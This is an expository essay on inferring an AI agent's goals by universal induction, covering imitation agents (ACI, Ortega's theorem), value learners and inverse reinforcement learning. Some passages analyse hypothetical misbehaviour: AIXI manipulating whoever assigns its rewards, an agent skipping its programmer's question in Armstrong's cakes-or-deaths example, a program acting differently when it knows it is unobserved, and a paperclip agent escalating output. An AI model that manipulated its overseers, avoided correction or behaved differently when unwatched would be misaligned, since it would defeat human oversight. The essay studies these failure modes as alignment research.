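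The agent has a record of actions and the circumstances in which they occurred. It weighs the programs that would have produced those actions in those circumstances, as Solomonoff induction does, and acts out the continuation they predict. Suppose the record shows a gardener who watered the plants on each of the 200 days when the soil was dry, and on no other day. When the agent finds dry soil, nearly all the weight is on programs that water the plants, so it waters them without having been told that plants are worth keeping alive.

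In *ACI 3 The Origin of Goals and Utility*, Pyinya derives goals and utilities from the precedent. A goal is the most probable continuation of the precedent, and the utility of a future is the probability that it continues the precedent. These probabilities change as the precedent grows, so an ACI agent has no fixed utility function. Pyinya regards the usual rational agent, whose utility function is fixed, as an approximation to ACI that works while things change slowly.

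### The paperclip factory

A familiar worry about AI is that an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips would turn the whole world into them. In *The Ethics of ACI*, Pyinya compares this agent with an ACI agent that learns to make paperclips from a record of people making them. Both would learn to acquire resources, protect themselves and cooperate with people. If both became so capable that they no longer needed people, the agent with the paperclip goal would have no further reason to cooperate, but the ACI agent would continue because cooperation is part of the pattern it learned. Pyinya says that, for ACI, making a few paperclips in the normal way and filling the world with them are radically different behaviours.

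Whether the agent can tell which pattern to continue depends on the record. Suppose a factory made 100 boxes every day because its machine couldn't make more. Two programs fit this record equally well, "make 100 boxes" and "make as many boxes as the machine can". If the first is two bits shorter, it has 4/5 of their combined weight. If the factory then buys a machine that can make 10,000 boxes, an agent that samples from its predictions makes 100 boxes with probability 4/5 and 10,000 with probability 1/5. On a reference machine where the second program is two bits shorter, these probabilities are reversed.

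To distinguish between the two programs, the agent would need examples of people who could have made more paperclips and chose not to. Another year of records from the old machine wouldn't help, since both programs would predict them perfectly. Without examples of restraint, the agent would show restraint only if the program that predicts it is the simpler one.

The agent might also add its own actions to the precedent. In one-fifth of cases, it makes 10,000 boxes on the first day and counts this as another example of right behaviour. That rules out the 100-box program, so the agent makes 10,000 boxes every day from then on, even though it has learned nothing new about what the factory's owners would want.

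In *(A Failed Approach) From Precedent to Utility Function*, a post later rewritten because it contained many errors, Pyinya considered how an agent could know whether a new action is right. Survival sorts good actions from bad only slowly, so the agent would judge new actions by the utility function it derived from the old precedent. This check would favour the 100 boxes, with a utility of 4/5, over the 10,000, with a utility of 1/5. If the second program were the shorter one, the check would favour the 10,000 instead.

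### When everything counts as right

The record also has to leave out wrong behaviour. Suppose it covers every car that reached a certain stop sign, and 70 per cent of the drivers stopped while the rest drove through. If everything in the record counts as right, an ACI agent that samples from its predictions will stop 70 per cent of the time. The continuation that the agent predicts as most probable is then just a forecast of the traffic, and the utility of a future is the probability that it will happen.

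The same agent always stops if someone deletes the drivers who failed to stop from the observed histories, and never stops if someone deletes the others instead. The prior and the method of induction are the same in all three cases, so the difference in behaviour comes from whatever marks some histories as right. A function that does this is an objective, even if it is a list of examples that nobody could turn into a formula.

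Pyinya defines the perfect action as the result of Solomonoff induction on the precedent, and judges other actions by their distance from that result. It follows from this definition that, whatever the precedent, no agent can do better than induction unless it has outside information about ethics. For example, if the precedent is a record of all traffic, and drivers ignore a sign three times in ten, then perfect driving means ignoring the sign equally often.

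### Programs that write both sides

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) provides a theorem about how well such an agent would imitate, which Pyinya's posts lack. Ortega objects to defining agency as reward maximisation because people learn much of what they know from others. A child learns to apologise and take turns, and a new driver learns to merge, often without any explicit reward.

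AIXI's programs take the agent's actions as input, but in universal imitation a program generates both the actions and the observations. Given the history $h$, program $p$ assigns probability $\nu_p(a\mid h)$ to the next action $a$ and, after that action, probability $\nu_p(o\mid h,a)$ to the next observation $o$. The agent and the world take turns adding symbols to one shared stream, and a rule called the gate determines which of them adds the next symbol. The distinction between agent and environment comes from the gate and from how the agent updates its beliefs, not from the programs themselves.

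The update uses only what the world wrote. After $t$ rounds, the weight of program $p$ is

$$w(p\mid h)\;\propto\;w(p)\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu_p(o_k\mid h_{<k},a_k)$$

where $h_{<k}$ is the history before round $k$. An ordinary application of Bayes' theorem would also multiply in the probability that $p$ gave to each action. Ortega leaves these factors out because he treats the agent's actions as interventions, which are choices and not evidence. To act, the agent averages what the programs would do:

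$$\pi(a\mid h)=\sum_p w(p\mid h)\,\nu_p(a\mid h)$$

The agent then draws an action from these probabilities. Equivalently, it can draw a single program according to the weights and take the action that program outputs.

### Mistaking a choice for evidence

A medical example shows why the agent must drop the action factors. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two programs, each describing a doctor and a patient. In one, the patient has a bacterial infection and the doctor, who knows this, prescribes an antibiotic nine times in ten. In the other, the patient has a virus and the doctor prescribes the antibiotic one time in ten. A patient who takes the antibiotic recovers with probability 0.9 if the infection is bacterial and 0.3 if it is viral.

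If the agent watches a real doctor prescribe the antibiotic, it should raise the probability of an infection to 0.9, because the doctor knows what the patient has, and expect recovery with probability 0.84. If the agent writes the prescription itself, it has only drawn one of two equally likely actions, so the probability of an infection is still 0.5 and the probability of recovery is 0.6. In the notation of causal inference, the agent needs $P(\text{recovery}\mid\mathrm{do}(\text{antibiotic}))$, not $P(\text{recovery}\mid\text{antibiotic})$.

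Now suppose the agent prescribes the antibiotic, the patient doesn't recover, and the agent has to prescribe again.

| | If its own action counts as evidence | If only the patient's response counts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of infection at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After prescribing the antibiotic | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| After the patient fails to recover | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Chance that it prescribes the antibiotic again | 0.55 | 0.20 |

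The agent that learns from its own action still considers an infection more likely than not, although the only real evidence points strongly to a virus. Ortega calls this error self-delusion. It differs from the delusion box because the agent's observations are accurate and it misinterprets only its own behaviour. The paperclip agent that added its first day's output to the precedent made the same mistake.

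The problem matters for practical systems that learn to predict whole records of interaction and then act by continuing them. If such a system conditions on its own outputs as though a knowledgeable person had written them, it can become certain of things it has no evidence for.

Ortega and Daniel Braun avoided the error in an earlier method, the Bayesian control rule (2010). It uses the same kind of mixture, does not count the agent's own actions as evidence, and chooses actions by sampling. But such methods typically pair each model of the environment with the best policy for that environment under a specified objective. An agent that learns which environment it is in therefore also learns what to do, because a designer has already worked out the policy for each one. Without this pairing, the agent needs another way to learn which actions are appropriate.

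### What the responses leave open

The world's responses alone can't determine how the agent should act. Suppose two programs predict the same responses to every action, but one greets people with a bow and the other with a handshake. No observation of those responses can change the odds between the programs. If the bowing program starts with twice the weight of the other, the agent will bow two-thirds of the time forever. That ratio comes from the reference machine. If the agent counted its own greetings as evidence, it would settle on one of them, but only through self-delusion.

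Demonstrations show the agent what others do, but the agent also needs reason to think that the pattern applies to its own turns. Suppose it sees a list of French words with their English translations, then a French word with a blank beside it. A green light comes on before each translation that the world supplies, and a red light before each one that the agent must supply. The list fits a program that translates every word, but it also fits one that translates when the light is green and writes "banana" when it is red.

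Both programs predict every green translation correctly, so those translations never change their relative weights. If the "banana" program is three bits longer, it keeps 1/9 of their combined weight. The agent's own answers under the red light don't count as evidence. Even telling the agent it was wrong may not help, because a program can output "banana" and correctly predict the reply "wrong".

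Ortega calls this an identifiability problem. The programs agree on everything the agent has observed but prescribe different actions. Simplicity favours the honest translator here, but an agent with a constant one-in-nine chance of producing nonsense is unreliable. Many other programs would behave well under one light and badly under the other.

### A coin decides who writes

The remedy is to keep the agent from knowing who will write the next entry until it has worked out its probabilities for that entry. Before each translation, the gate tosses a coin to decide whether the world or the agent will write it. If the world writes, the agent's probabilities are a forecast, and the entry is evidence. If the agent writes, it draws its answer from the same probabilities.

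The shown entries now test the same predictions that the agent acts on, so the "banana" program can no longer predict well on those entries and still predict "banana" when the agent acts. If it gives "banana" a high probability at the next blank, it risks losing weight, because the world may fill that blank with a translation.

Ortega can then define the target action, which is what the agent should have written, as whatever the world would have written at that point instead. Everyone can see the target when the world writes, but it is counterfactual when the agent writes. In that case, one could compute it only by running a copy of the world onwards from the same history and reading what the copy writes.

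This is also a reason for the agent to sample its actions instead of always taking the most probable one, because only sampling can match the world's probabilities when the target is random. The argument assumes that those probabilities are worth matching. If there is one right answer and a careless teacher gets it wrong three times in ten, an agent that samples will learn to be wrong just as often.

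### How many mistakes the agent makes

The proof starts from dominance. If the true program, which generates everything the world writes, has a prior weight of $w$, the mixture's total excess log loss on the world's output is at most

$$C=-\ln w$$

This limit covers everything the world writes, including the shown entries. Let $\Delta_i$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence at entry $i$ between the target probabilities and the agent's. Every other part of the world's output makes a nonnegative contribution in expectation, so the expected sum of $\Delta_i$ over all the shown entries is at most $C$.

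It remains to say something about the entries that the agent must write. Both sets of probabilities, and therefore $\Delta_i$, depend only on the history before the coin toss. If the agent has to write with probability $\rho_i$, entry $i$ contributes $\rho_i\Delta_i$ on average to the divergence on the agent's entries and $(1-\rho_i)\Delta_i$ to the divergence on the shown entries. The ratio of these contributions is $\rho_i/(1-\rho_i)$, the odds that the agent must write. If the odds never exceed $r$, the total expected divergence on the agent's own entries is at most

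$$r\,C$$

When exactly one answer is right each time, this also limits the number of wrong answers. If the agent gives the right answer probability $p$, the divergence is $-\ln p$ and the chance of a wrong answer is $1-p$, which is at most $-\ln p$. So the expected number of wrong answers over an infinite future is at most $rC$.

If the true program has a weight of $2^{-100}$, $C$ is about 69.3. With a fair coin, $r$ is 1 and the agent makes at most about 69 mistakes in expectation. If the agent has to act nine times in ten, $r$ is 9 and the limit rises to about 624 expected mistakes.

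When the target is itself random, the theorem limits the expected number of times that the agent's probabilities differ from the world's by more than $\varepsilon$ to at most $rC/(2\varepsilon^2)$. At even odds and with $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 3,470, the same limit as for a passive predictor of a source with that weight. In this setting, an agent can therefore imitate about as reliably as a predictor can predict, a much stronger guarantee than AIXI has for its pursuit of reward.

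But the theorem requires that the demonstrations never stop. If the agent trains for a year and then works alone, the odds that it must act become infinite and the bound disappears. A better proof wouldn't remove this requirement, because a world in which the translations switch from English to Spanish after the first year is also computable, and an agent that receives no more demonstrations could never detect the change. Ortega says that his account fits large language models unusually well because they also act by continuing text, but the guarantee wouldn't automatically cover a model that stopped learning from demonstrations once people began to use it.

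The constant $C$ may also be large, because the true program has to generate the world's whole output, not only the behaviour to copy. "Stop at the sign" is a short rule, but a program that also produces the weather and the other traffic is much longer.

The theorem also doesn't limit how much harm a mistake can do. It compares each action with what the world would have produced after the same history, including the agent's earlier mistakes. If the agent drives into a ditch, that may count as one mistake, and its later actions are then compared with what a good driver would do in a ditch.

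### Any computable rule will do

The theorem applies to a wide range of behaviour. For any computable rule that assigns a response, or probabilities of responses, to each possible prompt, Ortega shows how to construct a world that teaches it. Each prompt appears infinitely often, and a coin toss determines each time whether the agent is shown the response or must give one. New prompts never stop appearing, but the agent makes only finitely many large errors. It must therefore eventually respond well even to prompts it has never seen, which it couldn't do by memorising examples.

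Ortega's agent doesn't need one reward that explains all its behaviour, because it can follow different rules for different kinds of prompt. One prompt might describe a problem and its rewards, and require the plan with the highest expected total. Another might set a safety limit that no amount of reward may override, or require a polite refusal. The taxi company's goal of earning the highest fares subject to a safety constraint broke the axioms for representing a goal by reward, but it would cause no difficulty here, provided the company's way of choosing is computable.

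This breadth is evidence against the idea that induction supplies the purpose, because the agent learns whichever rule its observations follow. Reversing a rule, like reversing a utility function, makes it pick the worst plan instead of the best. A program of nearly the same length can usually compute the reversed rule, and an agent in a different world can learn it with nearly the same number of mistakes.

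The theorem doesn't limit an agent without a goal to matching its human examples, a concern that Pyinya mentions. If the world writes optimal solutions to a class of planning problems, the agent will learn to produce optimal solutions to new problems in that class, including ones that no person could solve. But something in the world must already be able to write those solutions. If all the demonstrations come from mediocre planners, the agent will learn mediocre planning.

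### When showing and demanding differ

The bound depends on the coin being fair, or at least on the agent's visible history fully explaining its bias. Ortega describes two ways this condition can fail.

One is selection bias, in which the gate's decision is connected with an answer the agent can't predict. Suppose half the bends on a road are icy, but a learner can't see the ice. An instructor can, so she takes the wheel and brakes at every icy bend. She leaves the dry bends, where she wouldn't have braked, to the learner. The learner sees her brake whenever she drives a bend, so it brakes at every bend too, and is wrong each time it has the wheel. More demonstrations only make it more confident that it should brake.

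The other is that the agent can tell in advance which entries it will have to write. The red and green lights were an obvious example, but any recognisable difference in wording or timing would be enough. A program can then follow one rule for entries the agent is shown and another for entries the agent writes.

Neither condition is easy to meet outside a mathematical model. People tend to demonstrate when a task is important, and let a learner try when a mistake would do little harm. This isn't a problem if the learner can see everything that influenced the decision and still has a reasonable chance of being shown each kind of case. If the teacher knows something that the learner doesn't, the bound may not apply.

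Ortega says that his theorem doesn't show that the agent gets the most reward under any definition of reward, and that it isn't a safety guarantee. The theorem limits how far the agent's actions diverge from what the world would have written, but not what happens when the agent carries those actions out. Like Solomonoff induction, the agent is uncomputable. A computable agent that succeeds with every program of up to $n$ bits must have a length roughly proportional to $n$.

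### A reward in disguise?

A critic could say that these proposals still contain a hidden reward. Someone who marks each of ACI's histories as right or wrong could just as well have given AIXI a reward of 1 or 0. In Ortega's version, the agent tries to produce what the world would have written, so whoever writes the demonstrations decides what it will do.

Pyinya concedes much of this in *The Ethics of ACI*. AIXI leaves the choice of values to an outside party that assigns rewards, and ACI leaves it to experience. Pyinya argues that real examples may be more reliable than a utility function, which needs a value for every possible situation. This is a reasonable argument for a different way to specify an objective, but the agent still depends on someone or something to supply the examples.

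The two agents can behave quite differently given the same information about right and wrong, so the critic is wrong to treat them as equivalent. AIXI acts to get more reward, so it has a reason to manipulate whoever hands out the ones and zeros, as Hutter expected of his robot with a human teacher. An imitator uses these marks only to learn what past behaviour was like. It would manipulate its teacher if the people in the record manipulated theirs, or if manipulation were the simplest way to extend the pattern, but not to get a better mark.

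Ortega replies to the critic that reward is one kind of observation among many, alongside demonstrations, language and feedback. His agent may even ignore reward, because a program needs only accurate predictions to keep its weight, and one that takes a foolish action can still correctly predict the low reward that follows. Unlike AIXI, whose purpose is defined by reward, the agent learns to maximise reward only if the entries the world supplies follow that rule.

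The reply justifies avoiding the word "reward", but it doesn't answer the broader charge that an objective remains. Under the theorem, an action is a mistake when it differs from what the world would have written. This is a standard for choosing actions, and someone could have picked another, such as what the world would have written at its best. A designer also has to set up the gate and decide what counts as a single action. An action might be one keystroke or a whole laboratory procedure, and the agent can learn only from the results that come back after it. Ortega presents this as an advantage because the agent needs no separate setting for how far ahead to look, but the choice of interface partly serves the same purpose.

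A universal agent can predict its own actions and still need a reward. Self-AIXI (2023), for example, predicts its future actions and uses those predictions to estimate the total reward that would follow each action available now. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. Predicting its own behaviour saves it some planning but doesn't determine its goal.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) also has agents predict their own actions and keeps a reward. Its agents treat themselves as part of the world they predict, which matters when they meet others that run similar programs. If two copies of an agent must each decide whether to cooperate, one copy's choice is good evidence about the other's. Ortega's update discards this evidence. He likens his rule to causal decision theory, which treats a choice as an intervention when predicting its consequences. The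 disagreement is about what an agent may infer from its own choice, and resolving it doesn't require deciding what the agent should want.

### Evolution as the filter

Pyinya's other answer is that nobody has to mark histories as right, because natural selection filters them. An organism's ancestors all behaved well enough to reproduce, so it inherits behaviour that has succeeded and can continue it without a teacher. A reader of the withdrawn post objected that extinctions have precedents too. Pyinya replied that extinct species left no living organisms to carry their genes, whereas every ancestor of a living organism survived long enough to reproduce.

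This explains how an imitator's record could be filtered without anyone having an aim in mind. Active inference relies on the same history to explain why animals expect to be fed. But the filter keeps whatever led to descendants, including lucky accidents and successful cruelty, and it reflects past environments. It also helps little with an artificial agent that learns from human records. Many thieves had children, so the filter doesn't remove theft, and someone would still have to decide whether their thefts belong in the precedent.

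Pyinya grants that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is", but holds that one can derive what is right from examples of doing the right thing. The inference is fair because the examples are already labelled "right". Without that label, we can only predict from the record at the stop sign that 70 per cent of drivers will stop.

*ACI#6* presents a later, descriptive version of the model, which no longer prescribes what an agent should do. One aim of this version is to explain why individuals feel that they have goals and make choices. Pyinya compares an organism's memory with the bombers Abraham Wald studied in the Second World War. The planes that came back had little damage in certain places because planes hit there had not returned. Similarly, an organism remembers only what it survived. It may notice that other objects sometimes reach 1,000 kelvin but its own body never has, and conclude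 that its body follows a special rule against overheating. According to Pyinya, we call such rules goals.

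## Inferring ends from behaviour by simplicity

An agent that imitates people also copies their mistakes. It could do better by working out what they were trying to achieve and pursuing that instead. If universal induction could infer people's ends from a record of their behaviour, the designer could tell the agent to serve those ends without having to write them down.

### An agent unsure of its own utility function

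Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent that starts without a settled utility function. It has a set of candidates with a probability for each, and it updates these probabilities as it gains experience. If we leave out the choice of later actions, the agent picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here $h$ is a complete history that might follow the action, and $P(U\mid h)$ is the probability that the candidate $U$ is the right one, given everything that happens in $h$.

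The universal prior can supply $P(h\mid a)$ but not $P(U\mid h)$. A utility function predicts nothing, so no observation can be evidence for or against it until someone specifies how the data would depend on the right utility function.

The online discussion *value learners and wireheading* applies Dewey's agent to a drone delivering a sandwich. Suppose the drone gives equal weight to two utility functions, one that values delivery to the customer's home and one that values delivery to the office. The customer then phones and says "office". If the designer's rule is that customers name the right place 19 times in 20, the utility function that values delivery to the office now has a probability of 0.95. Then a passer-by holds up a sign with another address. The drone records the sign as accurately as it recorded the call, and induction can predict both kinds of event. The designer's rule determines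 whether the sign is evidence about where the sandwich should go, and if the rule counts every request, a thief can redirect the drone.

A badly designed rule can also give the agent a reason to avoid learning. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can first ask its programmer which to value. If it asks, it will bake the cake half the time and kill three people half the time. Suppose it judges these outcomes by its present values, which count each cake and each death as one half. Asking is then worth 1 on average, while killing three people without asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If it judges each outcome by the values it would hold after the answer, as the formula above requires, asking is worth 2 on average, so it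 asks.

That correction isn't always enough. Suppose the agent has worked out that the answer will be "cake", but its rule keeps the probabilities at one half until it hears the answer. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking still looks worth 1.5. Armstrong therefore requires that no action can change the expected probability of any utility function, even given some further fact. A Bayesian agent's beliefs about ordinary facts already work this way, because an agent that knows what it will learn should believe it now. A utility function can also satisfy the condition if its correctness depends on something already settled, such as what the programmer wanted before the question, but the designer has to specify what that is.

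### What behaviour leaves open

People's existing wants are an obvious choice of ends for the agent, and the obvious way to learn them is from people's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and identified the large number of them as a key difficulty.

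The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains their condition for a policy that always takes action $a_1$. For every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\succeq 0$$

$R$ lists the reward in each state, $P_a$ contains the probabilities of moving between states after action $a$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The vector $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ gives the expected total discounted reward from each state if the person always takes $a_1$. Under the condition, taking another action for one step never increases this expected total. If $R$ is zero everywhere, the condition holds for any policy, so any behaviour is consistent with the person wanting nothing.

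Ng and Russell exclude such solutions with heuristics. They prefer rewards that make the observed action much better than the next best one, and small rewards that are nonzero in only a few states. The preference for small rewards resembles a simplicity prior. The preference for a large gap between the two actions adds the assumption that the person had a good reason to act as they did.

The ambiguity also affects rewards that aren't zero. Suppose someone walks around a house, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. We could add 4.5 to her reward for entering the kitchen, subtract 0.5 for each step she stays there, and subtract 5 when she leaves. The payments cancel out after discounting, so they never change what she should do. In general, for any function $\Phi$ of the state, the reward

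$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbf{E}\big[\Phi(s')\big]-\Phi(s)$$

leads to the same behaviour as $r$, where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises that this ambiguity remains however rich the data are.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to reduce ambiguity about a person's reward by fixing the reward of one action in each state. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, this leaves $|S|(|A|-1)$ unknown rewards, the same as the number of free parameters in the policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observing the same person under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments can also reduce the ambiguity. Their result covers agents that choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best. To use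 any of these methods, researchers must know how a person's reward leads to their behaviour.

### Three explanations for a cup of tea

People make systematic mistakes, so this link between reward and behaviour is uncertain. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore treats behaviour as the product of two unknowns, a reward and a planner. The reward is what the person wants, and the planner is whatever turns that reward into behaviour, including all the person's skills and biases.

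Suppose Anna always takes tea when someone offers her tea or coffee. At least three pairs of planner and reward explain this.

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner | Prediction | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent tea-lover | 1 | −1 | Takes the drink with the higher reward | Tea | Tea |
| Perfectly incompetent coffee-lover | −1 | 1 | Takes the drink with the lower reward | Tea | Coffee |
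| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards are | Tea | Either |

Each explanation gave a probability of 1 to every cup of tea so far, so a thousand more cups would leave their relative weights unchanged.

We can't rule out the coffee-lover by watching Anna make other choices. Suppose she buys tea at £3 but not at £10. This fits a tea-lover whose reward is 5 for a cup of tea minus the pounds she spends. Buying is worth 2 at £3 and −5 at £10, compared with 0 for going without. Now reverse every reward, so that Anna dislikes tea and enjoys parting with money. Buying is then worth −2 at £3 and 5 at £10. If she always takes the worst option, she again buys at £3 and refuses at £10. Every new choice has a reversed explanation too, so unlike the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, this one doesn't go away when we observe the person in more environments.

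A simplicity prior gives the three explanations different weights, but not reliably the right ones. Suppose their shortest descriptions are 15 bits for the tea-lover, 16 for the coffee-lover and 9 for the creature of habit. The creature of habit then gets about 97.7 per cent of their combined weight, the tea-lover 1.5 per cent and the coffee-lover 0.8 per cent. An agent like Dewey's would serve tea, for an expected reward of about 0.008. It would serve coffee instead on a reference machine where the coffee-lover's description is slightly shorter than the tea-lover's.

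### The theorem and its proof

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's entire policy $\pi$ and how the environment works, so watching the person further would teach the observer nothing new. A reward function $R$ gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. A planner $p$ is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with the person's behaviour if $p(R)=\pi$.

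Their theorem, which assumes no simplicity prior, is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R)=\pi$. The proof is to choose the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. They add a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the observer then does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss. For example, an observer that always serves Anna tea may be wrong every time, while one that tosses a coin is wrong half the time, and no other rule guarantees better.

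Armstrong and Mindermann test whether simplicity excludes such contrived planners, as it excludes contrived hypotheses in science. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity $K(p,R)$, and build three "degenerate" pairs directly from the policy $\pi$. The first combines a reward of zero everywhere with the planner $p_\pi$, which always returns $\pi$. The second gives a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The third negates that reward, and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

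The argument that these pairs are simple has two steps. Given any compatible pair, a short program can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so $K(\pi)$ exceeds $K(p,R)$ by at most a constant. Given the policy, another short program can build a degenerate pair, so its complexity exceeds $K(\pi)$ by at most a constant. Together, these steps give

$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(p,R)+c$$

for every compatible pair, including the simplest, and the other two degenerate pairs obey the same kind of bound. The constant $c$ depends on the programming language but not on the person.

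The result about reversed rewards is even easier to prove. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ would do with $-R$. Then $(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$, and since a short program can reverse both parts of a pair,

$$\big|K(-p,-R)-K(p,R)\big|\le c$$

Penalising slow programs doesn't solve the problem, because a planner that ignores the reward takes about as long to run as the policy itself.

A constant of a few bits can still matter. If reversing Anna's planner and reward takes ten extra bits, the hypothesis that she loves tea starts with 1,024 times the weight of the hypothesis that she loves coffee. This advantage comes from the reference machine, and no data can correct it because the two hypotheses always predict the same behaviour.

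### Is the right explanation more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, from qualitative arguments, that any split people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable split has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The correct split has to separate the part of the chocolate price that came from those digits from the part that came from liking chocolate. They also point out that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, and can change when someone hears a new argument.

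A critic could reply that the argument shows only that the reasonable split is complex. Human behaviour is complex too, and its shortest description might be the split we want, especially if something like a planner and a reward produces the behaviour. The argument might also prove too much. We could explain the history of the universe with an empty initial state and a single law that lists every event. It would be only slightly longer than the shortest explanation, but few people would conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

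The objection weakens the conjecture but does not affect the result about reversed rewards. The comparison with physics also leaves out the observer's purpose. Someone who only wants to forecast Anna's choices can use any of the three explanations, but someone who wants to help her needs to know the reward, and the explanations differ on what it is.

### Adding assumptions about rationality

People infer one another's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions beyond simplicity that we did not learn from observation, which they call normative assumptions. A common one in machine learning is noisy rationality, under which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. If Anna takes tea nine times in ten and coffee otherwise, tea must be worth $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, more to her than coffee. This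 rules out the possibility that she prefers coffee but is bad at choosing it. But if she takes tea mostly because the teapot is nearer, the inference is wrong, and more observations of the same kind would make the observer more confident in it.

One could try to learn the planner instead of assuming it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that simplicity isn't enough, and reviews methods that study people in tasks with known rewards. For example, an observer who knows that drivers want to avoid obstacles can estimate how skilled a driver is. Similarly, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that if we know a player serving in a game gets 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, we have a better chance of working out what the player believes. Someone must still supply the known rewards and assume that people plan in much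 the same way when their rewards are unknown.

The agent's beliefs are also unknown. Anna might love coffee but take tea because she thinks the coffee pot is empty. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behaviour determines an agent's model of the world, and treats that model as only partly identifiable.

### Asking her, or looking inside

Asking Anna what she likes isn't enough on its own, because speaking is also behaviour. A perfectly incompetent coffee-lover would say "I prefer tea" for the same reason that she takes it. Anna's answer helps only if we assume that people usually try to tell the truth and succeed. This assumption about how her words relate to her wants is sensible, but we didn't derive it from simplicity.

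Information about how a person reaches her decisions could help more. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and infer from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. She calls in both cases, but uses a different algorithm. If she wants the money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. If she wants to flatter Bob, she estimates it from his behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

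An observer who could read the algorithm might tell these apart, but only by knowing what its variables stand for. A program's variables may have helpful names such as "probability of winning", but a brain's have no labels. On the AI Alignment Forum, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that one would also need a function that turns the model into beliefs, preferences and biases. Hypotheses that fit behaviour equally well can predict different brain data, so brain data add evidence. They don't determine which part of the mechanism a helper should treat as the person's goal and which part as a mistake.

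### Measuring how goal-directed behaviour is

Another approach is to ask whether a goal explains the behaviour better than a simple reaction does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two mixtures of hypotheses. The hypotheses in one are devices, which map inputs directly to outputs, and those in the other are agents, which have a goal and usually take one of the best actions for reaching it. Each mixture starts with a probability of 1/2, which is then updated on the observed behaviour using Bayes' theorem.

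They tested this on a small grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. They calculated that an object that ran in circles for 25 steps was almost certainly a device, and that one that went straight to the magenta balloon had about a 99.9 per cent probability of being an agent. Another object took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when it needed only 36, but a goal still explained its path far better than a set of reactions did.

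The method doesn't resolve the tea example. Agents in these mixtures choose wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$, and Orseau and colleagues average over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1. With only two drinks, an agent with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 always takes the one she doesn't want. After $T$ cups of tea, their formulas therefore assign the observed choices a probability of $1/(T+1)$ whether the agent is a tea-lover, a coffee-lover or a device with a fixed context. If the prior probability is 1/2 for the device, which represents habit, and 1/4 for each goal, those probabilities never change. On the grid there were usually several wrong moves, so an agent that always chose wrongly would have had to spread its probability among them.

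Now suppose Anna gets what she wants more often than not, so $\varepsilon$ is below 1/2. After ten cups, the same data that were useless without this assumption favour the tea-lover over the coffee-lover by 2,047 to 1. The tea-lover and the creature of habit remain about equally likely.

Orseau and colleagues suggest one could use Solomonoff's prior for both devices and goals. But the universal mixture of devices includes programs that run any computable agent. Describing an agent as a device therefore takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, which limits how strongly behaviour can favour the description with a goal. They consider a prior that also penalises computation time, but then everything might look like an agent, because the time agent hypotheses spend planning would go unpenalised. They would compensate by doubling the penalty for complex goals.

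Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a measure that rewards competence directly. It weighs a utility function $U$ for a person with policy $\pi$ in proportion to

$$\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi'}\big[\pi'\text{ does at least as well as }\pi\text{ by }U\big]}$$

where $\pi'$ is a random policy, with simpler policies more likely. Suppose the goals "tea" and "coffee" take 5 bits each, and "no preference" takes 1 bit. If one random policy in 256 gets as much tea as Anna, the tea goal has a weight of $256/32$, or 8. Every policy gets at least as much coffee as she does, so the coffee goal has a weight of only 1/32. Every policy also does equally well by someone with no preference, which gives that hypothesis a weight of 1/2. The tea-lover ends up with about 94 per cent of the total.

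This excludes the perfectly incompetent coffee-lover, but only because the measure counts success at something as evidence of wanting it. It therefore misses goals that people pursue badly. A beginner who loses every game of chess to a master does no better than a random player, so the measure provides no evidence that she wants to win.

### Leaving behaviour whole

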